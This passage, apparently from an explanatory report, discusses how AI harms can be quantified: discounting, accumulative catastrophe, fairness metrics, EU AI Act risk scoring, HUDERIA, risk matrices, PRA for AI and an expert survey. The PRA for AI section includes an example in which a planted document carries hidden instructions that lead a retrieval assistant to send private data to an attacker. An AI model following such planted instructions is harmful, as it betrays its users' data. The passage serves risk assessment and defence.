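The first term, δ, is how much less a harm counts just because it happens later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and η is how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people. Economists can forecast growth, but they cannot determine from data how much weight future people deserve. Ramsey thought δ should be zero. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% for δ and 1 for η. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, has used 1.5% and 2. With growth of 1.3%, Stern's values give a discount rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's give 4.1%. The $1 million of damage is then worth $249,000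 today at Stern's rate and $18,000 at Nordhaus's.

Some economists prefer to base the discount rate on market interest rates. This is also a value choice, because it takes the returns that people now alive will accept on their own savings and applies them to people not yet born.

We could price the loneliness in the earlier example similarly. If society valued preventing one year of severe loneliness at $5,000, an invented figure, the harm would come to about $90 per user per year, with a range of $10 to $180 across the trial's interval. The discount rate would hardly matter, because the harm happens in the same year as the use. It would matter much more for lost skills. A $10 billion loss 30 years from now is worth $6.6 billion today at Stern's rate and $3 billion at Nordhaus's.

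A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so a single price can apply to all emissions. But an hour with a chatbot could help one person and harm another, and next year's chatbot may behave differently. Carbon pricing does show that a harm can be priced without counting separate events. However, the price depends on a good model of how the exposure causes damage, and nobody has such a model for harm to public information.

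### Small harms that weaken institutions

Pricing each additional unit of harm works best when the units simply add up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how they might not. It distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes caused by a very powerful AI system, such as the takeover that Carlsmith analysed, from "accumulative" ones, in which many lesser harms gradually weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down.

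Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust and division hamper efforts to restore order, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

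An event tree could represent the blackout and what follows it, but not the years of small harms beforehand, which matter more. Suppose such a blackout happens once in 20 years, and society collapses only if emergency services, the banking system and public cooperation all fail. If each has a one in ten chance of failing in a blackout, independently of the others, we should expect a collapse once in 20,000 years. If small harms have raised each probability to one in two, we should expect one every 160 years. Blackouts have become no more common, and a record of past incidents might show nothing wrong.

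An analyst could put the higher probabilities into the event tree, but would have to get them from another source, because the tree takes probabilities as given. Its branches also cannot loop back. One of Kasirzadeh's examples contains such a loop, in which citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more surveillance, and each round further weakens democratic institutions.

Kasirzadeh suggests simulating such feedback. Even a very simple simulation can reveal damage that separate assessments would miss. Suppose a society's institutions have a strength of 100 points and repair themselves by 3% of their current strength each year, up to a maximum of 100. Four AI harms each remove one point a year. Any three of them would do no lasting damage, so separate assessments would find each harm tolerable. But all four together remove four points a year, and the institutions can repair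 at most three. As the institutions weaken, they also repair less, so the decline accelerates. They lose the first half of their strength in 31 years and the rest in 16.

The result is very sensitive to the repair rate. If institutions repaired 4% a year instead of 3%, they would never decline. Nobody knows the real rate, or whether a single rate is a sensible way to describe a society. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for an accumulative catastrophe and leaves the critical thresholds to later research.

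One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is ambiguous evidence, since most economies and governments recovered from it.

Kasirzadeh also accepts that the process is complex, but sees this as a reason to monitor many parts of society for early signs of trouble, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Monitoring does not require calculating a probability of collapse. In the simulation, a survey that could detect a five-point drop would reveal the decline within about five years, more than 40 years before the end. But somebody would first have to decide what to survey, and neither the strength of an institution nor the quality of public information has an agreed unit of measurement.

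## Can harms to rights and fairness be scored when people disagree about what counts as harm?

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and its AI system picks 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interviews. Anyone with the records can confirm these selection rates, but people may still disagree about whether the system has harmed the women. Some would object to any difference in the rates, while others would first ask how many applicants in each group could do the job well. This is a contested harm, meaning that its existence or severity depends on values people disagree about.

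Better data would help only up to a point. The company learns how well people work only if it hires them, so it can't count the good applicants its system rejected. And even with perfect records, some common definitions of fairness are incompatible.

### Two definitions of a fair score

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely American defendants are to commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend, so the rating meant the same for both groups.

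Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Four quantities describe the ratings within any group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rated high-risk.

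They are always related by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Reoffenders whom the tool rated high-risk make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV people were also rated high-risk but did not reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities gives the false alarms as a share of the whole group, and dividing the result by 1 − *p* gives the share of non-reoffenders who were rated high-risk.

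Suppose that a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but that the groups have different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Others rated high-risk | 171 of 500 | 103 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 34% | 15% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in Group A as in Group B. The developer could lower Group A's false positive rate to 15% without changing the PPV, but the tool would then miss about two-thirds of the reoffenders in Group A and only a fifth of those in Group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

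In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a risk score had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, that gap alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The severity of these errors can even be measured in time served. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer sentence. If the difference is two years, people in Group A who would not have reoffended will serve nearly five months more, on average, than such people in Group B. An analyst can calculate this gap exactly, but can't tell from the calculation whether it is worse than having a rating that means different things for different groups. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care most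 about false positives, while a judge who has only the rating may care more about what it predicts.

People can also dispute the base rates, because courts know only about the crimes that the police detect. If 60% of each group reoffended, and the police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the recorded rates would be 51% and 39%, and the whole difference would come from policing.

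### How the EU AI Act defines risk

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines the risk of a harm as its probability combined with its severity, a definition familiar in nuclear engineering. But the Act applies it to fundamental rights, such as human dignity, freedom of expression and protection from discrimination, as well as to health and safety. In 2021 the European Commission, which proposed the law, said that the effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

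Gasiola and colleagues divide the systems that the Act covers into three levels of risk. The Act prohibits systems with unacceptable risk, such as most software that infers employees' emotions. It allows high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring or to help judges interpret the law, if companies meet certain requirements and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It places few requirements on the rest. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission has never presented a specific method for calculating which risks belong to which level.

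Every part of the definition requires a choice. To estimate probability, an analyst has to decide which event to count and which end of the uncertainty range to use. To estimate severity, the analyst has to decide whose view of the harm matters. A house may be worth far more to its owner than to the market, and someone whose data leaks may lose nothing that an outsider can see.

Courts sometimes put a price on harms to rights. The EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay one man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to another country. That award compensated one person for one transfer, and the same transfer could be much worse for a dissident whose government is looking for him. Multiplying €400 by a million people to get €400 million would not account for such differences.

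The analyst must also decide how to combine probability and severity. Analysts usually multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results to get the expected harm. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this doesn't fit the Act, partly because the Act's rules also depend on a system's purpose. An employer may not use emotion recognition to monitor how staff feel, but may use it for medical or safety reasons. The same software, with the same error rate, can therefore be banned for one purpose and allowed for another. In a nuclear risk assessment, by contrast, a plant's benefits don't affect its calculated core damage frequency, and regulators consider them separately, if at all.

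### Putting severity first

Multiplying probability by severity also makes terrible but improbable harms look small. Suppose we could score severity, with a misdirected job advertisement at 1 and a wrongful imprisonment at 1,000. If a police system causes a wrongful imprisonment once in 100,000 uses, its expected harm is 0.01 per use. If an advertising system misdirects one advertisement in 20, its expected harm is 0.05 per advertisement, which makes it five times as risky by this measure.

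A regulator could instead take what Gasiola and colleagues call a "severity-first" approach. It would first assess how bad each system's harms could be, then estimate probabilities only for systems above some severity threshold. It would fully investigate the police system but might not investigate the advertising system at all.

They argue that the Act implicitly works this way. It bans the police, with some exceptions, from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, regardless of how often those systems make mistakes. For high-risk systems, lawmakers first listed uses that could do serious harm, and a company can then remove its system from that category by showing that it poses no significant risk. This reading is reasonable, but the Act's definition of risk does not rank severity above probability. Two of the prohibitions, on manipulating people and on exploiting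 their vulnerabilities, apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Engineering has precedents for judging severity before likelihood. Aviation regulators classify a failure by its effects before they ask how likely it is, and makers of medical software assume that a program will fail and classify it by the harm that could result. This approach is particularly useful for rights because it doesn't require a unit of severity. The analyst needs only an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring the distance between them, and a threshold on that scale.

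The weakness is that small harms to many people may never reach the threshold. If a system slightly misleads 50 million voters, a regulator who considers the effect on each voter will stop at the first step. The regulator can include the number of people affected in severity, but then has to decide how many slight harms equal one grave harm, which is the kind of question the ranking was supposed to avoid.

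### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues warn about "risk hacking", which means choosing convenient definitions. Companies benefit from risk hacking under the Act because they do much of the classifying themselves and a lower classification means fewer obligations.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 decisions made by its credit-scoring system and finds that two were discriminatory. The best estimate of the rate of discrimination is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.7%. If the system makes a million decisions a year, the company could use the bottom of the interval and report about 240 cases of discrimination, while a cautious regulator could use the top and expect about 7,200, and neither would be making a mathematical error. The company could also define discrimination more narrowly, so that only one of the two decisions counts.

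A rule could fix some of this by specifying the interval and the sample size, so that the regulator could repeat the calculation. Severity ratings are harder to check. If a company rates the loss of privacy from its product as "medium", an inspector who thinks it should be "high" has no measurement to support that view.

### Are rights limits or quantities?

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to measure risks to rights at all. They see a right as a boundary that others must not cross. If the police torture one suspect in a million, they have still done something forbidden, and treating the other suspects well does not make up for it. These scholars object even to talk of an "acceptable level" of risk to a right, because it implies that some violations are permissible.

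Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, agree that a violation is a yes-or-no matter and that a right can be violated without any damage to money or health. But they argue that an *interference* with a right comes in degrees, and that only some interferences are serious enough to be violations. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with the stranger's private life. Filming the stranger is worse, filming through a living-room window is worse still, and filming in a toilet is among the most serious interferences. The EU's Court of Justice also requires governments that restrict privacy to justify the restriction by "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

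The filming example is persuasive because all four acts intrude on the same right, each more than the last. It does not show how to compare filming someone at home with wrongly refusing them a loan. The court's test is also narrower than a general ranking, since the court uses it to decide whether a particular purpose is important enough to justify a particular interference.

On a stricter view, which Mantelero (2024) describes in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, assessors consider probability and severity only when it is uncertain whether a practice would violate a right. A clear violation is unlawful even if further damage is unlikely. Malgieri and Santos reply that people will disagree about which cases are clear, and that companies can't always wait for a court to decide.

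This position also changes what a probability means. Suppose a lawyer says a new product with a million users has a "30% risk" of violating privacy. The lawyer may mean that it will violate the privacy of about 300,000 users, or that there is a 30% chance a court will find the product unlawful for everyone, in which case there are either a million violations or none. The expected number of violations is the same, but more testing of the product would help only with the first kind of uncertainty.

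Malgieri and Santos propose ranking interferences with rights using three kinds of evidence. The first is what the law indicates, including how long an infringement lasts, how many people it could affect and whether it can be reversed. The second is how serious the infringement seems to the individual, their group and society. The third is what actually changes in people's lives. Assessors would rate each factor low, medium or high, then judge the case as a whole without a formula.

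Using people's perceptions to score severity has some support in law, since the European Court of Human Rights considers how serious a violation seems to the person who complains. But people can't resent surveillance they don't know about, so a well-hidden system could be scored as less severe than an obvious one. Malgieri and Santos deal only with severity, partly because they think likelihood is easier to quantify once severity is clear, though that is optimistic for many AI harms.

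### How HUDERIA scores severity

The AI Act requires some organisations to assess risks to fundamental rights, whether or not the theory is settled. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that buys a hiring system is generally exempt, though the system's developer must still assess risks to rights.

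One widely discussed method is HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, drafted the original proposal. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022), in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, gave each possible harm up to four points for gravity, up to two for the number of people affected and up to four for likelihood. The total could range from 2.5 to 10. Their worked example includes these scores:

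| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Total | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of life or of physical, psychological or moral integrity | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | High |
| Discrimination | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Humiliation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Low |

The proposal also treated some rights as limits. If a system might harm people's dignity and they could not choose to deal with a human instead, the assessor was told to stop and reconsider the project, whatever its score.

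Adding up these points settles some moral questions without any argument for the answers. A catastrophic harm that is unlikely and affects fewer than 10,000 people gets 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 points, a moderate risk. A minor harm that is very likely and affects more than a million people gets 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, a high risk. Some people would agree with that ranking, but others would think it obviously wrong.

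Mantelero objects that the proposal assumed a catastrophic harm is always irreversible and a "serious" one is temporary, although a serious harm can also be permanent. Mantelero also objects that it counted the people affected in absolute numbers. If a national health system discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the harm would get the lowest score for people affected, even though it reached the entire group.

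The version that the Council of Europe eventually adopted has no such formula. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides severity into three parts:

- Scale is how serious the harm would be, especially for the most vulnerable people.
- Scope is how many people it would affect and for how long.
- Reversibility is how far those people could be restored to their earlier situation, and with how much effort.

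Assessors consider these alongside probability for each right and each affected group. They also consider what proportion of a group the system would harm, so the 5,000 patients would now count as highly exposed. They may combine the answers numerically, in a grid or by judgement. They may also decide early that a system is incompatible with human rights and should not be used.

This flexibility avoids the arbitrary points, but it makes results harder to compare. Two HUDERIA teams could follow the guidance carefully and still rate the same system differently, for example because one considers humiliation worse than the other does. The teams that analysed the ammonia plant could at least agree on pipe lengths and run their calculations again. HUDERIA is also voluntary, so no government has to accept its results.

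### Numbers or words?

Other methods have kept numerical scores. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (MediaLaws, 2025) describes FRIAct, which gives a percentage for a system's impact on each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In a completed example for a system called LoanLens, the impact on human dignity scores 10 for intensity and 2 for the effort needed to remedy it. The severity level is their average, 6, and with a probability level of 1, the final "impact significance" is 6%.

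It is unclear what the 6% score for dignity measures, since it is neither the probability that somebody will be degraded nor the share of dignity a person would lose. The right to property and the freedom to conduct a business also score 6%, but the method has no way to show that the three impacts are equally bad. Averaging also allows an easy remedy to offset an intense harm. For example, an impact that scores 6 for intensity and 6 for the considerable effort needed to repair it would get the same severity level as the impact on dignity.

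Canada's government scores automated systems with a questionnaire that assigns points to their features. Mantelero calculates that effects on rights can account for at most 20 of the 126 impact points. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions may reduce its impact score by 15%. Mantelero finds no evidence for either percentage. Making a decision system harder for disabled people to use adds four points, and having particularly vulnerable clients adds three. The value judgments behind these precise-looking numbers are hard to find and therefore hard to challenge.

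Mantelero proposes rating harms in words rather than numbers because, he points out, nothing measures how much a credit-scoring system discriminates against a group the way a thermometer measures the temperature of a room. Experts rate the gravity of a harm and the effort needed to reverse it as low, medium, high or very high, and a grid combines the two ratings into a severity level. Another grid combines the probability of harm with the share of the relevant group who are exposed. The method produces a separate risk level for each right.

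He does not combine those levels into an overall score, because strong protection for one right does not compensate for damage to another. A lender can't excuse a discriminatory system by pointing to its excellent data security. Averaging would also make a system that poses a very high risk to one right and a low risk to nine others look safer than one that poses a medium risk to all ten. If rights conflict, the assessor rates each one before weighing them against each other.

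Using words instead of numbers still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which squares of the grid count as "high". Grids of this kind also have well-known statistical defects. But a reader is less likely to mistake "high" for a measurement or to multiply it by something.

### When the same total falls on different people

People who agreed on a unit of harm could still disagree about how to add it up across people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, warn that the obvious method, summing each person's expected harm, can give inappropriate answers.

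Suppose that a government is choosing between three AI systems to manage benefits for 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a minority. Each system makes mistakes that cost recipients $1 million a year in total:

| System | Who loses money | Loss for each of them | Average loss in the minority | Average loss among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 10,000 people | $100 | $100 | $100 |
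| B | 100 people at random | $10,000 | $100 | $100 |
| C | 100 members of the minority | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

A calculation of expected harm gives the same result for these systems. But many people would prefer A to B, because almost anyone can cope with losing $100, while losing $10,000 could leave a family homeless. And many would consider C much worse than B, although the same number of people lose the same amount in both.

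An analyst could give large losses more weight. If the weight of a loss rises with its square, B is 100 times as bad as A. If it rises with the power of 1.5, B is only 10 times as bad. Data on the systems can't show which power is right, just as climate data can't show how much weight future people deserve. Such rules also can't distinguish B from C, because they depend only on how much each person loses, not on who that person is.

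The size of each loss also depends on what we compare it with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same researchers, mentions a simple measure that compares what happened to a person with a default outcome. If the default is that the person receives a benefit, a refusal is a harm. If the default is that the person receives nothing until the government approves the claim, the same refusal may leave them no worse off. Choosing this default is partly a judgment about what people are entitled to, whereas an ordinary baseline, such as how often human drivers crash, is a fact that analysts try to discover.

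An analyst can publish how the losses fall on different groups instead of a single total, much as a risk curve shows losses of different sizes, and leave the choice between A, B and C to elected officials. But someone must decide which groups to compare, preferably before seeing the results. Suppose that the government chose B and that an auditor divided the 10,000 recipients by sex, age and ethnicity into 40 groups of 250. Each group would have 2.5 victims on average, but one or two groups would probably have six or more by chance alone. An auditor looking for discrimination could present those groups as evidence of it, and a government that wanted to deny discrimination could choose broader groups in which the differences disappeared.

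## What do semi-quantitative methods put in place of a probability?

Semi-quantitative methods sort harms into ranked levels or broad numerical bands. The original HUDERIA proposal did this for harms to rights, and engineers, governments and AI researchers use similar methods for many other harms. An assessor who can't say whether a failure has a 1 in 300 or a 1 in 700 chance may still be confident that the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

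### Matrices, failure scores and tenfold bands

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The assessor finds the square that fits a harm, and the square's colour or label gives the risk level. Many matrices use only words, such as "unlikely" and "major". Others attach numbers to the levels, and then it is possible to work out the average loss in each square. Here is an invented example:

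| Chance per year | $10,000 loss | $100,000 loss | $1 million loss | $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Each level on the severity and likelihood scales is ten times the one below it, so going up one level in severity exactly offsets going down one level in likelihood. Assessors can therefore number the levels and add those numbers instead of multiplying severity by likelihood. This works only if the steps are tenfold, which nobody can check when the levels have names but no quantities attached.

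Each row and column covers a band of values. One square might cover a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of losing between $1 million and $10 million. Risks in that square can have average losses anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million, a hundredfold range. Wide bands make the assessment possible but limit how informative the result is.

Manufacturers often use failure mode and effects analysis, which adds a third factor. Engineers list the ways a product could fail and score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (where 10 means that checks would almost never catch it). They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000 and generally address the failures with the highest numbers first.

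Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot occasionally misplaces the decimal point in a dose. The engineers might score this 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, then multiply the scores to get 216. If a pharmacist then starts checking every dose, the detectability score might fall to 2 and the product to 54, even though the chatbot makes as many mistakes as before.

The scores are ranks, so combining them gives neither a probability nor an expected loss. On one widely used automotive scale, an occurrence score of 4 meant about one failure in 10,000 and a score of 8 meant about one in 50. Going from 4 to 8 therefore meant a 200-fold increase in the failure rate but only doubled the risk priority number.

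### The UK's National Risk Register

The British government uses a matrix in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could affect the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that remains plausible once they have set aside highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance of that scenario over two years for deliberate attacks and over five years for accidents and natural hazards. Recent editions have used five levels:

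| Level | Chance of the scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 |

Both scales rise in roughly fivefold steps. The impact score includes deaths, economic cost, environmental damage and the loss of essential services.

A reasonable worst case is a single point on what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve. If officials give a 3% chance to a flood that kills 500 people, the register does not show the chance of a flood that kills 50, which may be much higher. This suits the register's purpose of helping people prepare for emergencies, because a hospital that can cope with the larger flood can probably cope with the smaller one.

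The matrix covers only acute risks, meaning events that would need an emergency response. The 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security, so AI was not placed on the matrix. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would still fit one of the register's cyberattack scenarios, but that scenario's score would not show how much of the risk came from AI.

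### PRA for AI, step by step

PRA for AI, a framework that Wisakanto and colleagues published in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to adapt these tools to general-purpose AI. Despite the framework's name, assessors using it choose bands instead of calculating probabilities. An accompanying spreadsheet guides them through the work.

The assessors start from a list of about 60 "aspects" of an AI system and its surroundings, in four categories:

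- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as plan or use software tools.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects that could be dangerous, such as biology or computer security.
- Affordances are the access and resources it has, including who can use it and how fast it runs.
- Impact domains are the places where harm could occur: individuals, society and the natural world.

For each aspect, the assessors imagine that it reaches the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harms the system could cause by doing something well, such as inventing a new kind of scam, or badly, such as misjudging conditions in a nuclear plant. More thorough versions also examine pairs of aspects, but 60 aspects form 1,770 pairs, so a team has to choose which ones to examine.

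The second step is to trace a pathway from the aspect to a harm. Assessors can work forward from the aspect, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. In one of the framework's examples, an AI assistant can add outside documents to the files it searches. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. When a user later asks a question that leads the assistant to retrieve the document, the assistant follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

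Pathways can also include diffuse harms. The framework lists ways that harm can spread or grow, including small harms accumulating into a large one, but it has no formula for how fast this happens. For most effects on society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely on structured judgement, supported by whatever evidence exists.

The third step is to rate the severity of the outcome on a six-level scale. These are its rows for deaths and for social disruption, with the second paraphrased:

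| Level | Deaths, at least | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal | 1 | Big protests that noticeably hurt the economy |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | Serious riots in several cities |
| 3. Severe | 700 | Rioting across a wide area, or martial law |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | One large state breaks down, or several become very unstable |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | Order and government break down in dozens of countries |
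| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | Civilisation collapses in most places |

Each death threshold is roughly the previous one multiplied by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence (21, 34, 55, 89, 144), so the steps get wider towards the top. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern to reflect how AI harm could cascade from a local incident to a global one.

No formula connects the second column to the first. The scale can rank social harms alongside physical ones only because its designers decided which harms were equally bad. For example, the table treats serious riots in several cities as comparable to 20 deaths. It also has at least one apparent misprint, since it lists 12 million people out of work for a year at level 4 and only 15,000 at level 5.

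The fourth step is to estimate the likelihood over a stated period, such as one or five years. Assessors break the pathway into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply these estimates together. Test results can support some of the estimates. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence about one step. Assessors then place the overall likelihood in one of nine bands, most of which span a factor of ten. The top band runs from certainty to 1 in 10, the next from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on.

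Suppose assessors are considering an attack on a city's emergency services that would kill about 1,000 people. They estimate a 50% chance that the AI system can help with it, a 10% chance that somebody then tries within five years, and a 1% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A matrix combines this band with severity level 3 to give a risk level of 4, on a scale from 0 to 9. The risk level would be the same if the true chance were 1 in 8,000, because that falls in the same band.

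Finally, the spreadsheet produces a report card with the highest risk level found in each group of aspects, and the highest level overall. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that many minor risks can't dilute a serious one. If members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-supported estimate.

But taking the maximum doesn't account for how risks add up. If the assessors found ten separate attacks like the one above, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 200. That is in the next band up, where the risk level would be 5, but the report card would still show 4. In a full probabilistic risk assessment, the analyst would add the scenarios together. The level on the report card can therefore be too high, because it comes from the most pessimistic assessor, or too low, because it doesn't reflect the number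 of scenarios. Readers can check for the second problem in two other documents the spreadsheet produces: a count of the scenarios in each square of the matrix and a log of the reasoning behind them.

Nobody appears to have published a completed assessment of an AI system. *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool*, from CARMA, the research centre that developed the framework, lists a detailed case study among its upcoming features. Until at least two teams have assessed the same system, we can't know whether different teams would give it similar scores. The ammonia exercise tested this for chemical plants.

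### What 272 experts meant by a 10% chance of catastrophe

Researchers can also use levels to survey opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For 18 of the 24, the average expert gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

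The experts did not answer a yes-or-no question about catastrophe. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this first for a future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, without further measures against AI risks, and then for one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are some of the results:

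| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers | 16.6% | 7% |

All 24 risks stayed at or above 5% even with pragmatic efforts. The study did not specify those efforts, so one expert may have imagined new laws and another a few voluntary standards.

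The meaning of these percentages depends on how "catastrophic" was defined. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it met the description in any of ten areas, such as more than a million deaths for physical harm or at least $100 billion for financial loss, which is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. These two thresholds imply that one death is equivalent to $100,000, whereas the lower levels of the PRA for AI scale imply $10 million. An expert who thought mainly about money could therefore reasonably give a much higher probability than one who thought about deaths, even if both expected the same events.

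Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it because test participants said it was too low and some estimates already put the damage from certain AI risks above it. The change left a gap in the scale. "Severe" losses still stop at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither that level nor the one above it.

The published scale also does not specify whether to measure a diffuse harm per error, per year, or over several years. Suppose AI-generated errors cost the world $25 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $125 billion, a catastrophe on this scale, but no single error or year would come close to the threshold.

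False information was one of the 18 risks, at 12.8%. For harmful content, the catastrophic level ranged from the breakdown of a society to a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. The examples given were civil wars and an inability to tell what is true. A civil war is easy enough to recognise, though people would disagree about whether AI-generated falsehoods had caused it. There is no agreed test for a worldwide breakdown of trust, so nobody will be able to tell whether the 12.8% was right.

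None of the ten areas covers work, so experts who rated inequality and unemployment had to express the harm of job losses as something else, such as financial loss or a violation of rights. For risks like these, the percentage is better read as a measure of how worried the experts are than as the probability of an event.

Even as a measure of worry, an average can hide disagreement among experts. If nine experts give a 1% chance and the tenth gives 91%, the average is 10%, which none of them gave. The number of risks above 10% is also uncertain. The 95% interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a somewhat different group of experts might have put that risk below 10%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference point and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

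The sample probably overrepresents people who are worried about these risks. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that are hard to understand. People who choose to study a danger may think it more serious than others do. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave far lower figures for an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least about 800 million people, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

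It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 percentages, because the risks overlap a great deal. Competition between developers, for instance, is dangerous mainly because it could lead to some of the other harms on the list, and one AI-assisted pandemic might count under several headings. If the risks were independent, with a 10% chance each, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe and warn readers not to infer it.

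### Ranking harms without assuming equal steps

Saeri and colleagues also ranked the risks by average severity, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5. The top three all scored 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44, so their order means very little. Averaging also treats the levels as equally far apart. A risk that is equally likely to turn out negligible or catastrophic therefore scores 3, the same as one that is certain to be "substantial". For physical harm, this gives a 50% chance of a million deaths the same score as a certainty of between 1 and 99 casualties, though most people would consider the first worse.

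*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a measure that uses the order of severity levels without requiring a number for how bad each one is. It applies the measure to records of AI incidents that people have labelled by type of harm. It finds that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and recommends dealing with those first.

Order alone is sometimes enough to rank two harms. Imagine three types of incident, each with 100 cases:

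| Type of incident | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Fraud | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Loss of privacy | 50 | 10 | 40 |

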